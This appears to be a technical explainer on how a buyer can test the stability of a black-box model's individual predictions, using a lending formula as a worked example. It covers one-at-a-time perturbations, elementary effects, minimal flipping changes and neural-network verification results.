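# Stability tests for individual model predictions, and how a buyer can run them on its own data

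## What a stability test measures

A stability test slightly changes a predictive model's input for one case and records whether the output changes. It is most useful to an organisation that buys a model, because it requires neither access to the model's internals nor knowledge of the right answers. Such a buyer usually has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the internals, and it often does not know the right answers for its own cases. Stability tests are part of the wider study of robustness, which is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions vary. Much of the literature uses the word "robustness" even for stability alone.

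A trained model is a formula or program with numerical settings that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit past examples well. The vendor, the organisation that supplies the model, usually then freezes these settings. The model's input is a record, which describes one case. Each item in the record, such as an income, a laboratory value or a field in a text form, is an attribute. Many models turn the attributes into a single number, the score, and the decision depends on whether the score is above or below a fixed value, the decision threshold.

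### A lending model

Take a lender whose model uses three attributes and computes the score

z = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt ratio + 0.3 × account age.

All three attributes are standardised, meaning they are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, so an income of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the average. The lender approves an application when z is above 0. One applicant has an income of 0.5, a debt ratio of 0.1 and an account age of 0. Income adds 0.40 to the score, the debt ratio subtracts 0.12 and account age adds nothing, so z is 0.28 and the lender approves the application. A record's margin is the distance between its score and the decision threshold. Here the margin is also 0.28, because the threshold is 0.

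A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to one or more attributes of a record. If the perturbed record crosses the threshold, for example from approval to refusal, the result is a flip. A change in z that doesn't change the decision is not a flip, however large.

Small changes matter to the lender because its records contain errors. A payslip may come from an unusual month, or the credit file may omit a debt. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 0.2 for income and 0.1 for both the debt ratio and account age, in the same standardised units. These numbers give only the typical size of the errors. A full perturbation distribution, a description of which input errors occur and how often, would also have to specify the shape of each error's distribution and whether an error in one attribute tends to accompany an error in another.

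A real buyer would rarely see the formula. It would send the model the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0 and get back "approve", perhaps with the score.

### Comparing two outputs

People usually judge a model by comparing its outputs with labels, the known correct answers. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid. The lender may wait years to find out, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A buyer testing a model on last month's applications has hardly any labels.

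A stability test compares a model's output for an original record with its output for a perturbed copy. The test does not use the correct answer, so it cannot show whether stable decisions are more likely to be right. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) bases its method on this comparison and gives the example of an insurer whose model rejects a customer. If the customer challenges the rejection, the insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. It might therefore check every prediction as a precaution and pass the less stable ones to a human assessor. The method also needs no access to the training data, so it works even if the classifier is a set of handwritten rules.

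### Stability and sensitivity in the ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to providing an official vocabulary. It is the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines stability as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when they change. The standard concerns formal proofs about neural networks, but its definitions also fit other models, including the lender's three-term formula.

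ISO/IEC distinguishes stability from sensitivity in a note to each definition: stability concerns changes that are noise, and sensitivity concerns changes that are informative. Without those notes, sensitivity would just be the opposite of stability. An error of a few pounds in a recorded income is noise, and it should not change a good lending model's output. The loss of a job is informative, and a model whose output did not change in response would be of little use to a lender. A buyer wants both properties, so a high stability figure by itself is weak evidence that a model is good, since a model that approves everybody is also perfectly stable.

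The published note on sensitivity appears to contain a drafting error. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition directly above it. The draft that went out for comment a year earlier, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), describes sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative", which makes sense. Presumably an editor copied "less likely" from the parallel note on stability. A buyer who wants to cite the standard in a contract would do better to cite the definition and leave out the note.

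Testing without labels still requires some knowledge of the right answer. According to ISO/IEC, a stability criterion, the rule for judging whether a model is stable enough, relies on some prior information about the expected output and suits situations where the expected answer is known to be similar across the changed inputs. The lender must know that the right answer does not depend on a small error in the recorded income, but it need not know whether the applicant will repay. This is much weaker knowledge than a label, and people who know the business often have it. The draft of the standard's third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), can therefore count tests that compare outputs among those that work without annotated data.

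A stability test assumes that small changes in the input should not change the output much, and that assumption can be wrong. ISO/IEC advises against using stability properties for chaotic systems, where tiny input differences correctly produce large output differences, except to compare networks. Lending has a milder version of this problem wherever a rule sets a sharp cutoff. If the law bars loans to people under 18, a one-day change in a date of birth should change some decisions, and a tester who counted those changes as instability would be penalizing the model for correct decisions.

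Two other properties have similar names. One is whether an unaltered record receives the same output after a vendor retrains the model on new data. The other is whether the explanation of a decision, such as a ranking of the attributes by influence, stays the same under a small perturbation. The explanation may shift even when the decision does not.

The word "reliability" also has several meanings. Scher and Trügler cite a 2021 draft in which NIST, the American standards institute, uses it for sensitivity to small changes in the input, whereas ISO/IEC treats robustness as one component of reliability. For a buyer, reliability normally means how dependably the model gives correct outputs in its own use, which a stability test does not measure.

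### One record, or every possible record

A stability result for one applicant applies only to that applicant. ISO/IEC distinguishes local robustness properties, which concern the surroundings of one sample input, from global properties, which hold over all possible inputs. In its example of a local property, a network that correctly classifies a photograph as a car should also classify every version of that photograph rotated by up to 5 degrees as a car. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines a model f as locally ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

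A global property cannot simply demand the same stability of every input x, because that demand makes no sense close to a decision border, as the same paper acknowledges. Under the lending formula, the lender would approve a possible applicant with z = 0.001 and refuse another, identical for all practical purposes, with z = −0.001. Any model that draws a line through a continuous range of scores produces such pairs, so a workable global definition has to relax the requirement near the line. Global properties are easier to state where each attribute has a plain meaning and a known range of valid values, as in ISO/IEC's example of systems that prevent aircraft collisions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "global" in another sense, for the combined effect of several input deviations, so a buyer who sees the word in a vendor's document should ask which sense the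 vendor intends.

A buyer's test falls between local and global. The buyer tests individual records and combines the local results. This does not meet the ISO/IEC definition of a "stability criterion", which applies to a whole domain of inputs rather than a set of examples. If 300 records produce no flips, the buyer knows that those 300 predictions were stable under the perturbations it tried. How much it can infer about other records depends on how it chose the 300.

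### The choices behind a stability figure

A buyer learns very little from a vendor's report that a model is "97 per cent stable", because the figure depends on which changes the tester allowed and how the tester compared the outputs and summarised the comparisons. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Lost in Vagueness* that one has to specify what should stay the same, and against which perturbations, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but, as they observe, sets no metrics or acceptability thresholds, so a vendor's appeal to the Act does not settle these choices for the buyer.

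A comparison of two medical image classifiers shows how much a stability test's result depends on which changes are tested. Both classifiers are neural networks of the same broad type. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers tried six kinds of deliberately misleading alteration on it. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tried it on American images. Each team could report a result on robustness, but neither result would help with the other team's question. Both teams also measured the loss of diagnostic performance, which requires labels. A buyer without labels has to test whether the output itself stays the same.

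This choice also includes deciding what counts as "small". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that the word requires a metric, and that all tools for analysing robustness ultimately rest on human decisions. For instance, the lender has to decide whether shifts of 0.1 in income and in the debt ratio count as equally small, even though recording errors are twice as large for income. It also has to decide whether to treat all changes within a fixed limit alike or to weight changes by how often they occur.

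The second choice is how to compare the outputs. Scher and Trügler count flips, scoring a perturbed record 0 if it receives the same class as the original and 1 if it receives a different one. For models whose output is a number, they count the output as changed only when the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. The two rules can disagree. A fall in z from 1.9 to 0.2 is not a flip, but a fall from 0.01 to −0.01 is. If the lender uses z only to approve or refuse applicants, only flips matter. If it also uses z to set the interest rate, the perturbation harms the first applicant far more than the second. Some vendors return only the decision, so their buyers can only count flips. If a system has a random element, the tester should first send the unaltered record several times to see how much the output varies by itself.

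The third choice is how to summarise the results. For one record, the tester can report whether any perturbation caused a flip, how small a change was enough to cause one, or the flip probability, which is the chance that a perturbation drawn from the stated distribution causes a flip. The flip rate is the average flip probability over a set of records, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose a tester perturbs each of 100 records 100 times and finds 200 flips, an estimated flip rate of 2 per cent. Every record may have flipped twice, or two records may have flipped every time and the other 98 never. In the second case, the buyer can send two applications to a human and has little to worry about in the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich had computed flip probability over a whole test set in work on image recognition, and Scher and Trügler applied the idea to single records. The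 insurer in their example has to answer to one particular customer, so it needs a result for that customer rather than an average over all of them.

A buyer comparing two vendors has to keep all these choices the same for both. ISO/IEC similarly requires any comparison between networks to use the same task, input domain and objective.

### Four approaches

Testers make these choices in four main ways, each of which measures something different about the applicant with z = 0.28. They can change one attribute at a time to see whether the approval depends on income, the debt ratio or account age, and how far each can move before the decision changes. They can search for the smallest change that alters the output, allowing any of the attributes to move together, to find how close the nearest refusal lies. They can estimate the flip probability under realistic errors, which is how likely ordinary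 mistakes in the lender's records are to turn this approval into a refusal. Finally, they can make changes that leave the meaning the same, such as rewording a job description for a model that also reads free text, and check whether two descriptions of the same applicant lead to the same decision.

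## Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest of the four approaches is to change one attribute of a record, leave the rest alone and run the model on the altered record. If the lender lowers the applicant's recorded income from 0.5 to 0.3 and the model still approves, an income error of that size would not by itself have made the model reject this applicant. The lender then restores the income and does the same with the debt ratio, then with account age. People who build simulation models call this one-factor-at-a-time analysis, and it is the most popular way to test such models, though it has severe critics.

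A buyer needs only black-box access and a spreadsheet to run this test. Moving each of k attributes one step up and one step down takes 2k queries, plus one for the unaltered record, so the lender needs 7 and a model with 23 attributes needs 47. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, describes the method as very simple and inexpensive in the manual for its Uranie software. Because only one attribute changes at a time, any change in the output must come from that attribute. Even critics such as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, grant that this makes the results easy to interpret. A lender that finds an approval depends on the recorded income can ask for a second payslip. If it knew only that some share of realistic errors would flip the decision, it would not know which document to check.

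If an altered record gets a different decision, that also proves the decision is unstable under that change, even if the tester left other changes untried. The objections to the method concern records for which it finds no change that alters the decision.

### Numbers, categories and blanks

The tester has to choose how far to move a numeric attribute. The natural unit is the attribute's recording error, which in the lending example is 0.2 for income and 0.1 for the other two attributes. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, instead measure the step as a percentage of the attribute's spread across all records. They mostly use 2 or 5 per cent, which suits their purpose of checking whether a model's output is smooth close to a record. The lender's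 income errors amount to 20 per cent of the spread, so a 2 per cent step would test errors only a tenth the size of those the lender makes.

Two of their precautions are worth copying. They round attributes that only take whole numbers, such as age in years, because a model should not be penalized for how it handles values that never occur. They also replace any value outside the observed range with the nearest value inside it. The buyer should both increase and decrease each attribute, and try smaller steps too, since the largest step does not always produce the largest change in the prediction.

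Categories have no obvious step size, so changing a customer's education from "university" to "high school" could be a small change or a large one. Prakash R and colleagues decide by comparing how often each group defaulted. In their data on credit card customers in Taiwan, 23.5 per cent of those with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6 per cent of those with a high school education and 7.7 per cent of those listed as "others". A change from university to high school therefore counts as small, and a change from university to "others" counts as large.

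This calculation needs labels, which the buyer often lacks. It also makes "married" almost identical to the "others" category of marital status, although that similarity wouldn't lead anyone to confuse a married person with a divorced one. Prakash R and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is artificial and that expert knowledge may do better. For a test of recording errors, the relevant expert is whoever fills in the forms. If clerks often enter self-employed people as employees, the tester should try that swap, and can leave out swaps that nobody makes. Some swaps produce impossible records, such as a summer date with a winter temperature.

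To see how the vendor's system treats missing data, the tester can delete a value from a record and check what the model returns. If a value is already missing, the tester can fill in each valid value in turn to see whether the decision depends on it. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) uses the same idea to prove that gaps in the training data cannot affect a prediction, by letting each missing value take any valid value.

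The two tests can give different results for the same attribute. Suppose the credit file does not give the applicant's account age, and the vendor's system fills the gap with the average, which is 0. The deletion test shows no change, because the applicant's account age was already 0. The filling test shows that the model refuses the loan for any account age of −0.93 or lower, which would cover about 18 per cent of applicants if account ages follow a bell curve. Ordinary errors in account age are too small to matter for this applicant, but a missing account age could determine whether the applicant gets the loan.

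### Three summaries of a single change

The tester can summarise the results for each attribute in three ways. The largest output change is the most the score moves when the attribute changes by a realistic amount, here up to 1.5 error standard deviations in either direction. The local slope is the change in the score per unit of change in the attribute. The tester estimates it by changing the attribute by a tiny amount h and computing (z after − z before) / h. The distance to the flip is the smallest change in the attribute that changes the decision, divided by the standard deviation of that attribute's recording error.

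For the applicant with z = 0.28, the lender gets these figures:

| Attribute | Largest change in z within 1.5 error standard deviations | Local slope | Change that flips the decision | Distance to the flip, in error standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.24 | 0.8 | fall of 0.35 | 1.75 |
| Debt ratio | 0.18 | −1.2 | rise of 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Account age | 0.045 | 0.3 | fall of 0.93 | 9.3 |

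The income figure comes from dividing the margin by the slope (0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35) and then by the error (0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75). Income is the greater concern, even though the debt ratio has the steeper slope, because the lender records income half as precisely. A lender that compared only the slopes would focus on checking the debt ratio instead of income.

A buyer can measure the distance to the flip even if the vendor returns only "approve" or "refuse" and no score. The tester finds a value that flips the decision, tries the midpoint between it and the original value, and keeps halving the interval that contains the flip. Seven halvings narrow an interval of 1 to less than 0.01. The result is reliable only if the decision changes just once between the two starting values, so it is safer to try a coarse series of values first.

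The largest output change depends heavily on the step. At 1.5 error standard deviations, changing any single attribute leaves the decision the same, but at 2, changing income flips it, with z falling to −0.04. The tester should fix the step before seeing any results, and a buyer should ask a vendor which step it used.

### Profiles of a record and its neighbours

A ceteris-paribus ("other things being equal") profile shows more than these summaries. It plots the model's output for one record as one attribute varies across its range and the others stay fixed. Each point requires one query. For the applicant, the income profile is a straight line that rises by 0.8 for each unit of income and crosses the decision threshold at 0.15. For a less regular model, the profile shows whether the score approaches the threshold gradually or abruptly, and whether it crosses more than once.

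The profile describes one record, and a slightly different record might have a different profile. In *Local-diagnostics Plots*, Biecek and Burzykowski check for this with a local-stability plot, which draws the record's profile together with those of its nearest neighbours, the most similar records in the data. They have often found about 20 neighbours enough. They measure similarity with Gower's measure, which compares two records attribute by attribute and averages the results. For a number, it takes the difference as a share of the observed range, and for a category, it records whether the two values match. It can therefore handle records that mix numbers and categories, but it gives every attribute the same weight, whether or not the model relies on it, and ignores correlations between attributes.

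Profiles that lie close together suggest that the prediction is stable around the record, and parallel profiles suggest that the model is additive there, meaning that the effect of the plotted attribute does not depend on the values of the others. Biecek and Burzykowski use a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. For Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, the age profiles of ten neighbours lie fairly close together. The profiles for ticket class are also close but not parallel, so the effect of class depends on the passenger's other attributes. For another passenger, Johnny D, the age profiles lie well apart, which Biecek and Burzykowski take as a sign of possible instability.

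A buyer can draw the same plot with its own records as neighbours. The profiles don't require labels, but the full version of the plot does, because it also marks how far each neighbour's prediction was from the truth. The graph should also show the decision threshold, since applicants with similar profiles can still get different decisions. Under the lending formula all profiles are parallel, yet a neighbour with an income of 0.3 and a debt ratio of 0.2 has a score of 0 and is refused, although its income profile is only 0.12 below the applicant's. This counts against the model only if the two applicants deserve the same answer, and they may not, since neighbours are different people and may differ by more than a recording error. Biecek and Burzykowski concede that the plots are complex and provide no objective measure of quality, and recommend them mainly for exploration.

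### Why slopes mislead for tree models

Many models for tabular data consist of decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 0.45, and gives the same output for every record with the same results. Its profile is therefore flat between jumps. A model that adds up hundreds of trees has many small jumps instead of a few large ones.

Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a tree that gives this applicant a score of 0.28 for any income above 0.45 and −0.10 for any income below it. A tester who lowers the income by 0.01 finds a slope of 0 and might conclude that income doesn't matter. With a step of 0.06 the slope is 6.3, and with a step of 0.2 it is 1.9. None of these slopes describes the model, because each depends on the step the tester chose. The distance to the flip is 0.05, a quarter of the error's standard deviation, which correctly shows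 that the decision is fragile.

Prakash R and colleagues found this behaviour in the Taiwanese credit data, where they compared a regression model, a neural network and boosted trees. They first perturbed all the attributes together to find the records with the most volatile predictions, then perturbed suspicious attributes one by one, and one of the monthly bill amounts stood out. They plotted each model's average response to that attribute across all records, which is the average of the ceteris-paribus profiles. The curve for the boosted trees was the most jagged of the three. The neural network's curve showed a similar relationship but was smoother.

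A large jump may still be right, for instance where the default rate really does climb steeply at a certain level of debt. To tell such sensitivity from instability, Prakash R and colleagues look for reversals, where the output rises and then falls as the attribute moves a short way in one direction. A buyer can count these from the profile alone. It is hard to see why risk should rise, fall and rise again within a few hundred dollars of a bill. For one of the payment amounts, the boosted trees showed both a sharp transition and many reversals, and the team attributed the volatility to a mixture of sensitivity and instability. The team still preferred the boosted trees overall, partly because they predicted defaults best on the test data.

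### What single changes miss

Changing one attribute at a time cannot show what happens when several are wrong at once. In the lending example, changing an attribute by 1.5 error standard deviations lowers z by 0.24 for income, 0.18 for the debt ratio and 0.045 for account age. The lender still approves the application after any one of these changes, but all three together lower z by 0.465, to −0.185, and the lender refuses it.

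A buyer could have predicted this flip from the single changes, because the lending formula is additive. The income error uses up 86 per cent of the margin, the debt error 64 per cent and the account-age error 16 per cent. The total is 166 per cent, and anything over 100 per cent flips the decision. If the model is linear, a buyer who sees only decisions can calculate the same total by dividing each error by the change in that attribute that would flip the decision on its own, then adding the results.

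Adding up the effects of single changes gives the wrong result when attributes interact. Suppose the lender's model also subtracts 0.3 from the score z whenever income is below 0.4 and the debt ratio is above 0.15. Lowering the applicant's income to 0.38 leaves z at 0.184, and raising the debt ratio to 0.16 leaves it at 0.208. The sum of the two effects predicts a score of 0.112 and an approval. But the two changes together trigger the extra rule, so z falls to −0.188 and the lender refuses, even though each change is only 0.6 error standard deviations. No single change to this record, however large, could have revealed the rule, because the rule needs both conditions and the original record meets neither.

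Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave the objection a geometric form. Picture all the possible combinations of three attributes as a cube with sides of length 1 and the original record at the centre. Moving one attribute by up to half a unit leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner. Every point the tester can reach lies within the ball that just fits inside the cube, which fills about 52 per cent of it. With ten attributes the ball's share is

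π⁵/5! × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025,

or a quarter of one per cent. Even this flatters the method, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, because the tester visits only a cross of ten lines inside the ball. Their review of 280 highly cited papers found that 34 per cent relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which they accept only for linear models.

Their main concern is models of climates, economies and the like, where the starting point is just the modeller's preferred set of assumptions. The 2017 preprint of the review lists modellers' attachment to that point among the reasons why the habit persists. There is a better reason to stay close to the starting point in a stability test, because the lender wants to know about this applicant and not about every possible one. But the objection still applies. The ball fills the same share of a small cube as of a large one, so the corners dominate even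 when the cube is no wider than the recording errors. The objection also holds even though extreme errors are rare. If ten attributes have independent, bell-shaped errors, about 95 per cent of joint errors lie more than two standard deviations from the true record, with each attribute measured in standard deviations of its own error. A test that moves single attributes by up to two standard deviations doesn't reach any of those errors.

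The geometry only shows which inputs the tester has not tried. How much that matters depends on the model and on how errors arise. If a clerk occasionally mistypes one field, changing a single attribute is the realistic test. Other errors affect several attributes at once. For example, if a lender calculates the debt ratio by dividing debts by income, one understated payslip makes the applicant's recorded income too low and the debt ratio too high, and both count against the applicant.

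The Taiwanese data, which include six monthly bill amounts that tend to rise and fall together, give some idea of the size of the effect. Prakash R and colleagues perturbed all numeric attributes at once, first independently and then with these correlations preserved. With equal noise for all records, the correlated perturbations changed the outputs by 12 to 17 per cent more on average, depending on the model. The models spread the influence of a customer's debt over several similar attributes, so changing a single bill reveals only part of it.

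### Elementary effects and chosen pairs

Morris proposed a remedy in 1991 that keeps the one-at-a-time step but repeats it from many starting points. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe and improve it. The tester sets a range for each attribute and picks a random starting point within those ranges. From there the tester changes one attribute, keeps the change, moves on to the next attribute, and continues in random order until each has moved once. Each step yields one elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the size of the step:

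dᵢ = [y(x with attribute i changed by Δ) − y(x)] / Δ.

For the lender, one such path might start from an income of 0.3, a debt ratio of 0.1 and an account age of 0, where z is 0.12. Raising the debt ratio by 0.1 brings z to 0, an effect of −1.2. Raising income by 0.2 then brings z to 0.16, an effect of 0.8, and raising account age by 0.1 brings it to 0.19, an effect of 0.3. This path takes four queries and gives three effects. In general, r paths through k attributes require r(k + 1) queries, and testers typically use between 10 and 50 paths. With ten paths, the lender needs 40 queries, while a model with 23 attributes needs 240, about five times as many as the basic test.

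The tester then summarises the effects of each attribute over all the paths. Morris used their mean and standard deviation. The mean can be close to 0 for an important attribute that raises the output in some places and lowers it in others, so Campolongo and colleagues added the mean of the absolute values. The standard deviation helps answer the combination objection because it measures how much an attribute's effect varies with the starting point. Under the original lending formula, the effect of income is 0.8 from every starting point, so the standard deviation is 0. With the extra rule, lowering income from 0.5 to 0.38 has an effect of 0.8 when the debt ratio is 0.1 and 3.3 when it is 0.16. A standard deviation well above 0 is therefore a sign that adding up the effects of single changes may give the wrong total, though it cannot distinguish an interaction from a curve or jump in the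 response to income alone.

Morris's method normally covers the whole range of inputs. To test one record, the buyer can narrow each attribute's range to within a couple of error standard deviations of the recorded value. The method needs scores, because if the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", the effect is zero at almost every step. Ten random paths can also miss a small region where a rule like the lender's applies. Campolongo and colleagues reduce that risk by generating 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and keeping the ten that lie furthest apart. This requires no extra queries because the buyer selects the paths before running the model.

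The tester can also move a group of attributes together, such as all those taken from the payslip. The number of queries then depends on the number of groups. A model with 200 attributes in ten groups needs 110 queries for ten paths, compared with 2,010 if each attribute moves separately, but the tester no longer learns which attributes within a group matter. Campolongo and colleagues tried this on a mathematical function with nine inputs, using three groups that each mixed important inputs with unimportant ones. The method correctly showed that the groups mattered to a similar degree but did not rank them exactly.

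A buyer can test attributes in pairs to find which combinations flip a decision. At 1.5 error standard deviations, changing income and the debt ratio together brings the applicant's score to −0.14, changing income and account age brings it to −0.005, and changing the debt ratio and account age leaves it at 0.055. The first two pairs flip the decision. With 23 attributes there are 253 pairs, and trying both directions for each attribute takes 1,012 queries per record. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a source, such as the payslip, and with attributes whose elementary effects varied.

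Testing pairs of changes can still miss a flip that takes three. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) examined how well results for one and two changes predict those for three and four. They applied alterations such as blur, zoom and brightness to images, each at up to five levels of severity, and measured how often a model remained correct. Three alterations, each either absent or at one of five levels, give 216 combinations. The team ran the 91 with at most two alterations and trained a second model on the results to predict the other 125. If the alterations acted independently, their success rates could simply be multiplied, so rates of 0.9 and 0.8 for two single changes would give 0.72 for both together. The second model was meant to capture departures from that rule. The team reports an error below 7 per cent for robustness averaged over many combinations. Where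 all three alterations were severe, a region with only untested combinations, the error reached about 11 percentage points for one of the tasks.

This supports testing pairs before anything larger, but it is indirect evidence for a lender. Four of the five tasks involved images and the fifth involved pairs of written questions, so none used a table of attributes. The team also measured accuracy over a whole dataset, which requires labels, and being able to predict that average may not help a tester predict whether the result for a particular record will flip. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions can fail when three changes interact in a way that pairwise tests miss, and they suggest running a few three-way tests where a tester suspects this.

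## Looking for the smallest change that alters the output

Testing attributes one or two at a time can miss a decision that changes only when several attributes shift slightly at once. The second approach allows all attributes to change together and measures the distance to the nearest record that gets a different decision.

People who favour this approach take a worst-case view, in which a prediction is stable only if no change within the allowed limits flips it. They argue that nobody knows the true distribution of input errors. The lender may have estimated the typical income error from the payslips it happened to check, but it would still know little about rare errors or about which errors occur together. They also point out that some applicants choose their inputs, and an average over random errors doesn't account for deliberate changes. An applicant who would be refused might move a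 debt to a relative just before applying, or apply after an unusually good month. The lender sees only the adjusted record, and may approve it even though the applicant's true record is very close to it and would be refused.

The tester's problem is to

minimise d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the decision for record x and d is a measure of distance. Scher and Trügler note that two fields solve this same problem under different names. Security researchers call x′ an adversarial example, while people who explain decisions to customers call it a counterfactual, as in "we would have refused you if your debts had been slightly higher". The distance to the nearest counterfactual can then serve as a stability score for the record.

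Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest flip. Any flip that a tester finds gives an upper bound, because the nearest flip cannot be further away. A lower bound is a distance within which no flip exists. It is much harder to obtain, because the tester has to rule out a flip at every record within that distance.

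### How the choice of distance changes the answer

For the lending formula, the lender can calculate the smallest change exactly. With ordinary straight-line distance, z falls fastest when the attributes change in proportion to their weights, at a rate of √(0.8² + 1.2² + 0.3²) = 1.47 per unit of distance. The nearest refusal is therefore 0.28 / 1.47 = 0.19 away. The applicant's record would reach it if income fell by 0.103, the debt ratio rose by 0.155 and account age fell by 0.039.

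This calculation ignores how precisely the lender records each attribute. If the lender measures each change in standard deviations of that attribute's recording error, the nearest refused record is a different one, with income lower by 0.22 and the debt ratio higher by only 0.08.

The tester also has to decide how to combine the changes in several attributes into one distance. Three rules are common, and they give these distances for the applicant:

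| Rule for combining changes | Distance in standard deviations across applicants | Distance in standard deviations of the recording error |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| Straight line | 0.19 | 1.38 |
| Count only the largest | 0.12 | 0.90 |

If the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each attribute, the smallest change that flips the decision alters only income, so its size is 1.75, the distance to the flip for income alone. If the size is instead the largest change to any one attribute, all the attributes can move by that amount without increasing it. When all three err by k of their own standard deviations in the unfavourable direction, z falls by (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.03) × k = 0.31k, so the approval holds as long as no error reaches 0.90 standard deviations. This second measure suits a lender that can set a limit on each error but doesn't know how the errors combine.

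The approach also detects interactions. Suppose the model again subtracts 0.3 when income is below 0.4 and the debt ratio is above 0.15. The safe limit then drops from 0.90 to 0.50 standard deviations.

### Proving that no flip exists

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a flip exists within a stated region. According to ISO/IEC, it ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The proof is short for the lending formula. If no error exceeds 0.9 standard deviations, income is at least 0.32, the debt ratio is at most 0.19 and account age is at least −0.09. The lowest possible score is then 0.256 − 0.228 − 0.027 = 0.001, which is still an approval.

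A neural network passes its inputs through many small calculations, called units, and a verifier calculates a range of possible values for each. Suppose a network computes the term 0.8 × income as the difference between two units, 2 × income and 1.2 × income. The lender wants to prove that the approval holds for any income from 0.4 to 0.6. The first unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.48 to 0.72, so a simple verifier calculates the lower limit of the difference as 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.12 for the debt ratio gives a lower limit for z of −0.04, so the verifier cannot prove that the approval holds.

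That limit is too low, because the first unit reaches its minimum at an income of 0.4 and the second reaches its maximum at 0.6. The verifier can raise it by splitting the range. The lower limit is 0.08 for incomes from 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.16 for incomes from 0.5 to 0.6. Both are above 0, which completes the proof. Better verifiers also track how the units depend on each other, so they need fewer splits.

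The number of splits can grow very quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. If they work as intended, they never prove anything false, but they may not reach an answer.

### Which models verifiers can handle

In 2018, Weng and colleagues considered exact methods of this kind plausible only for very small networks. The limits have moved a long way since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds on the units with repeated splitting, an approach that also led the 2025 round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025)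 describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its results varied greatly with the type of network:

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier, 30 inputs | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
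| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters, the settings that training adjusts, is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The tool settled every case for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left many open for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, even though these were about two thousand times smaller. The size of the region also matters, and some of the VGG16 cases altered only one pixel while others altered all 150,528. The transformer result looks worse than it would on ordinary cases because the problem set excluded cases that a basic method could easily prove.

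A small network that scores loan applications on a few dozen attributes resembles the first two rows more than the others, so a vendor could probably get a verdict for most records, but it would need a good tool. The competition's winner solved 94 per cent of the cases in the main track, while a deliberately simple verifier, included to show what non-experts could achieve, solved 46 per cent.

A verdict can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools. The fourth-placed tool had 94 and the winner had one. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other, and the report does not explain why. The people who set these problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that this makes the set a poor check for false proofs. A buyer who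 receives a proof should ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool agrees.

The competition covers only neural networks, so its results do not carry over to the tree models common in lending. A single tree is easy to verify because each of its final outputs applies to a box-shaped region of inputs, and a program can check every box that overlaps the allowed changes. A model that adds up many trees is harder to verify because the number of output combinations multiplies with each tree. With 200 trees of eight outputs each, there are 8²⁰⁰ combinations. Most are impossible, for instance because one tree's output requires an income below 0.3 and another's requires an income above 0.5, but the verifier still has to rule them out efficiently.

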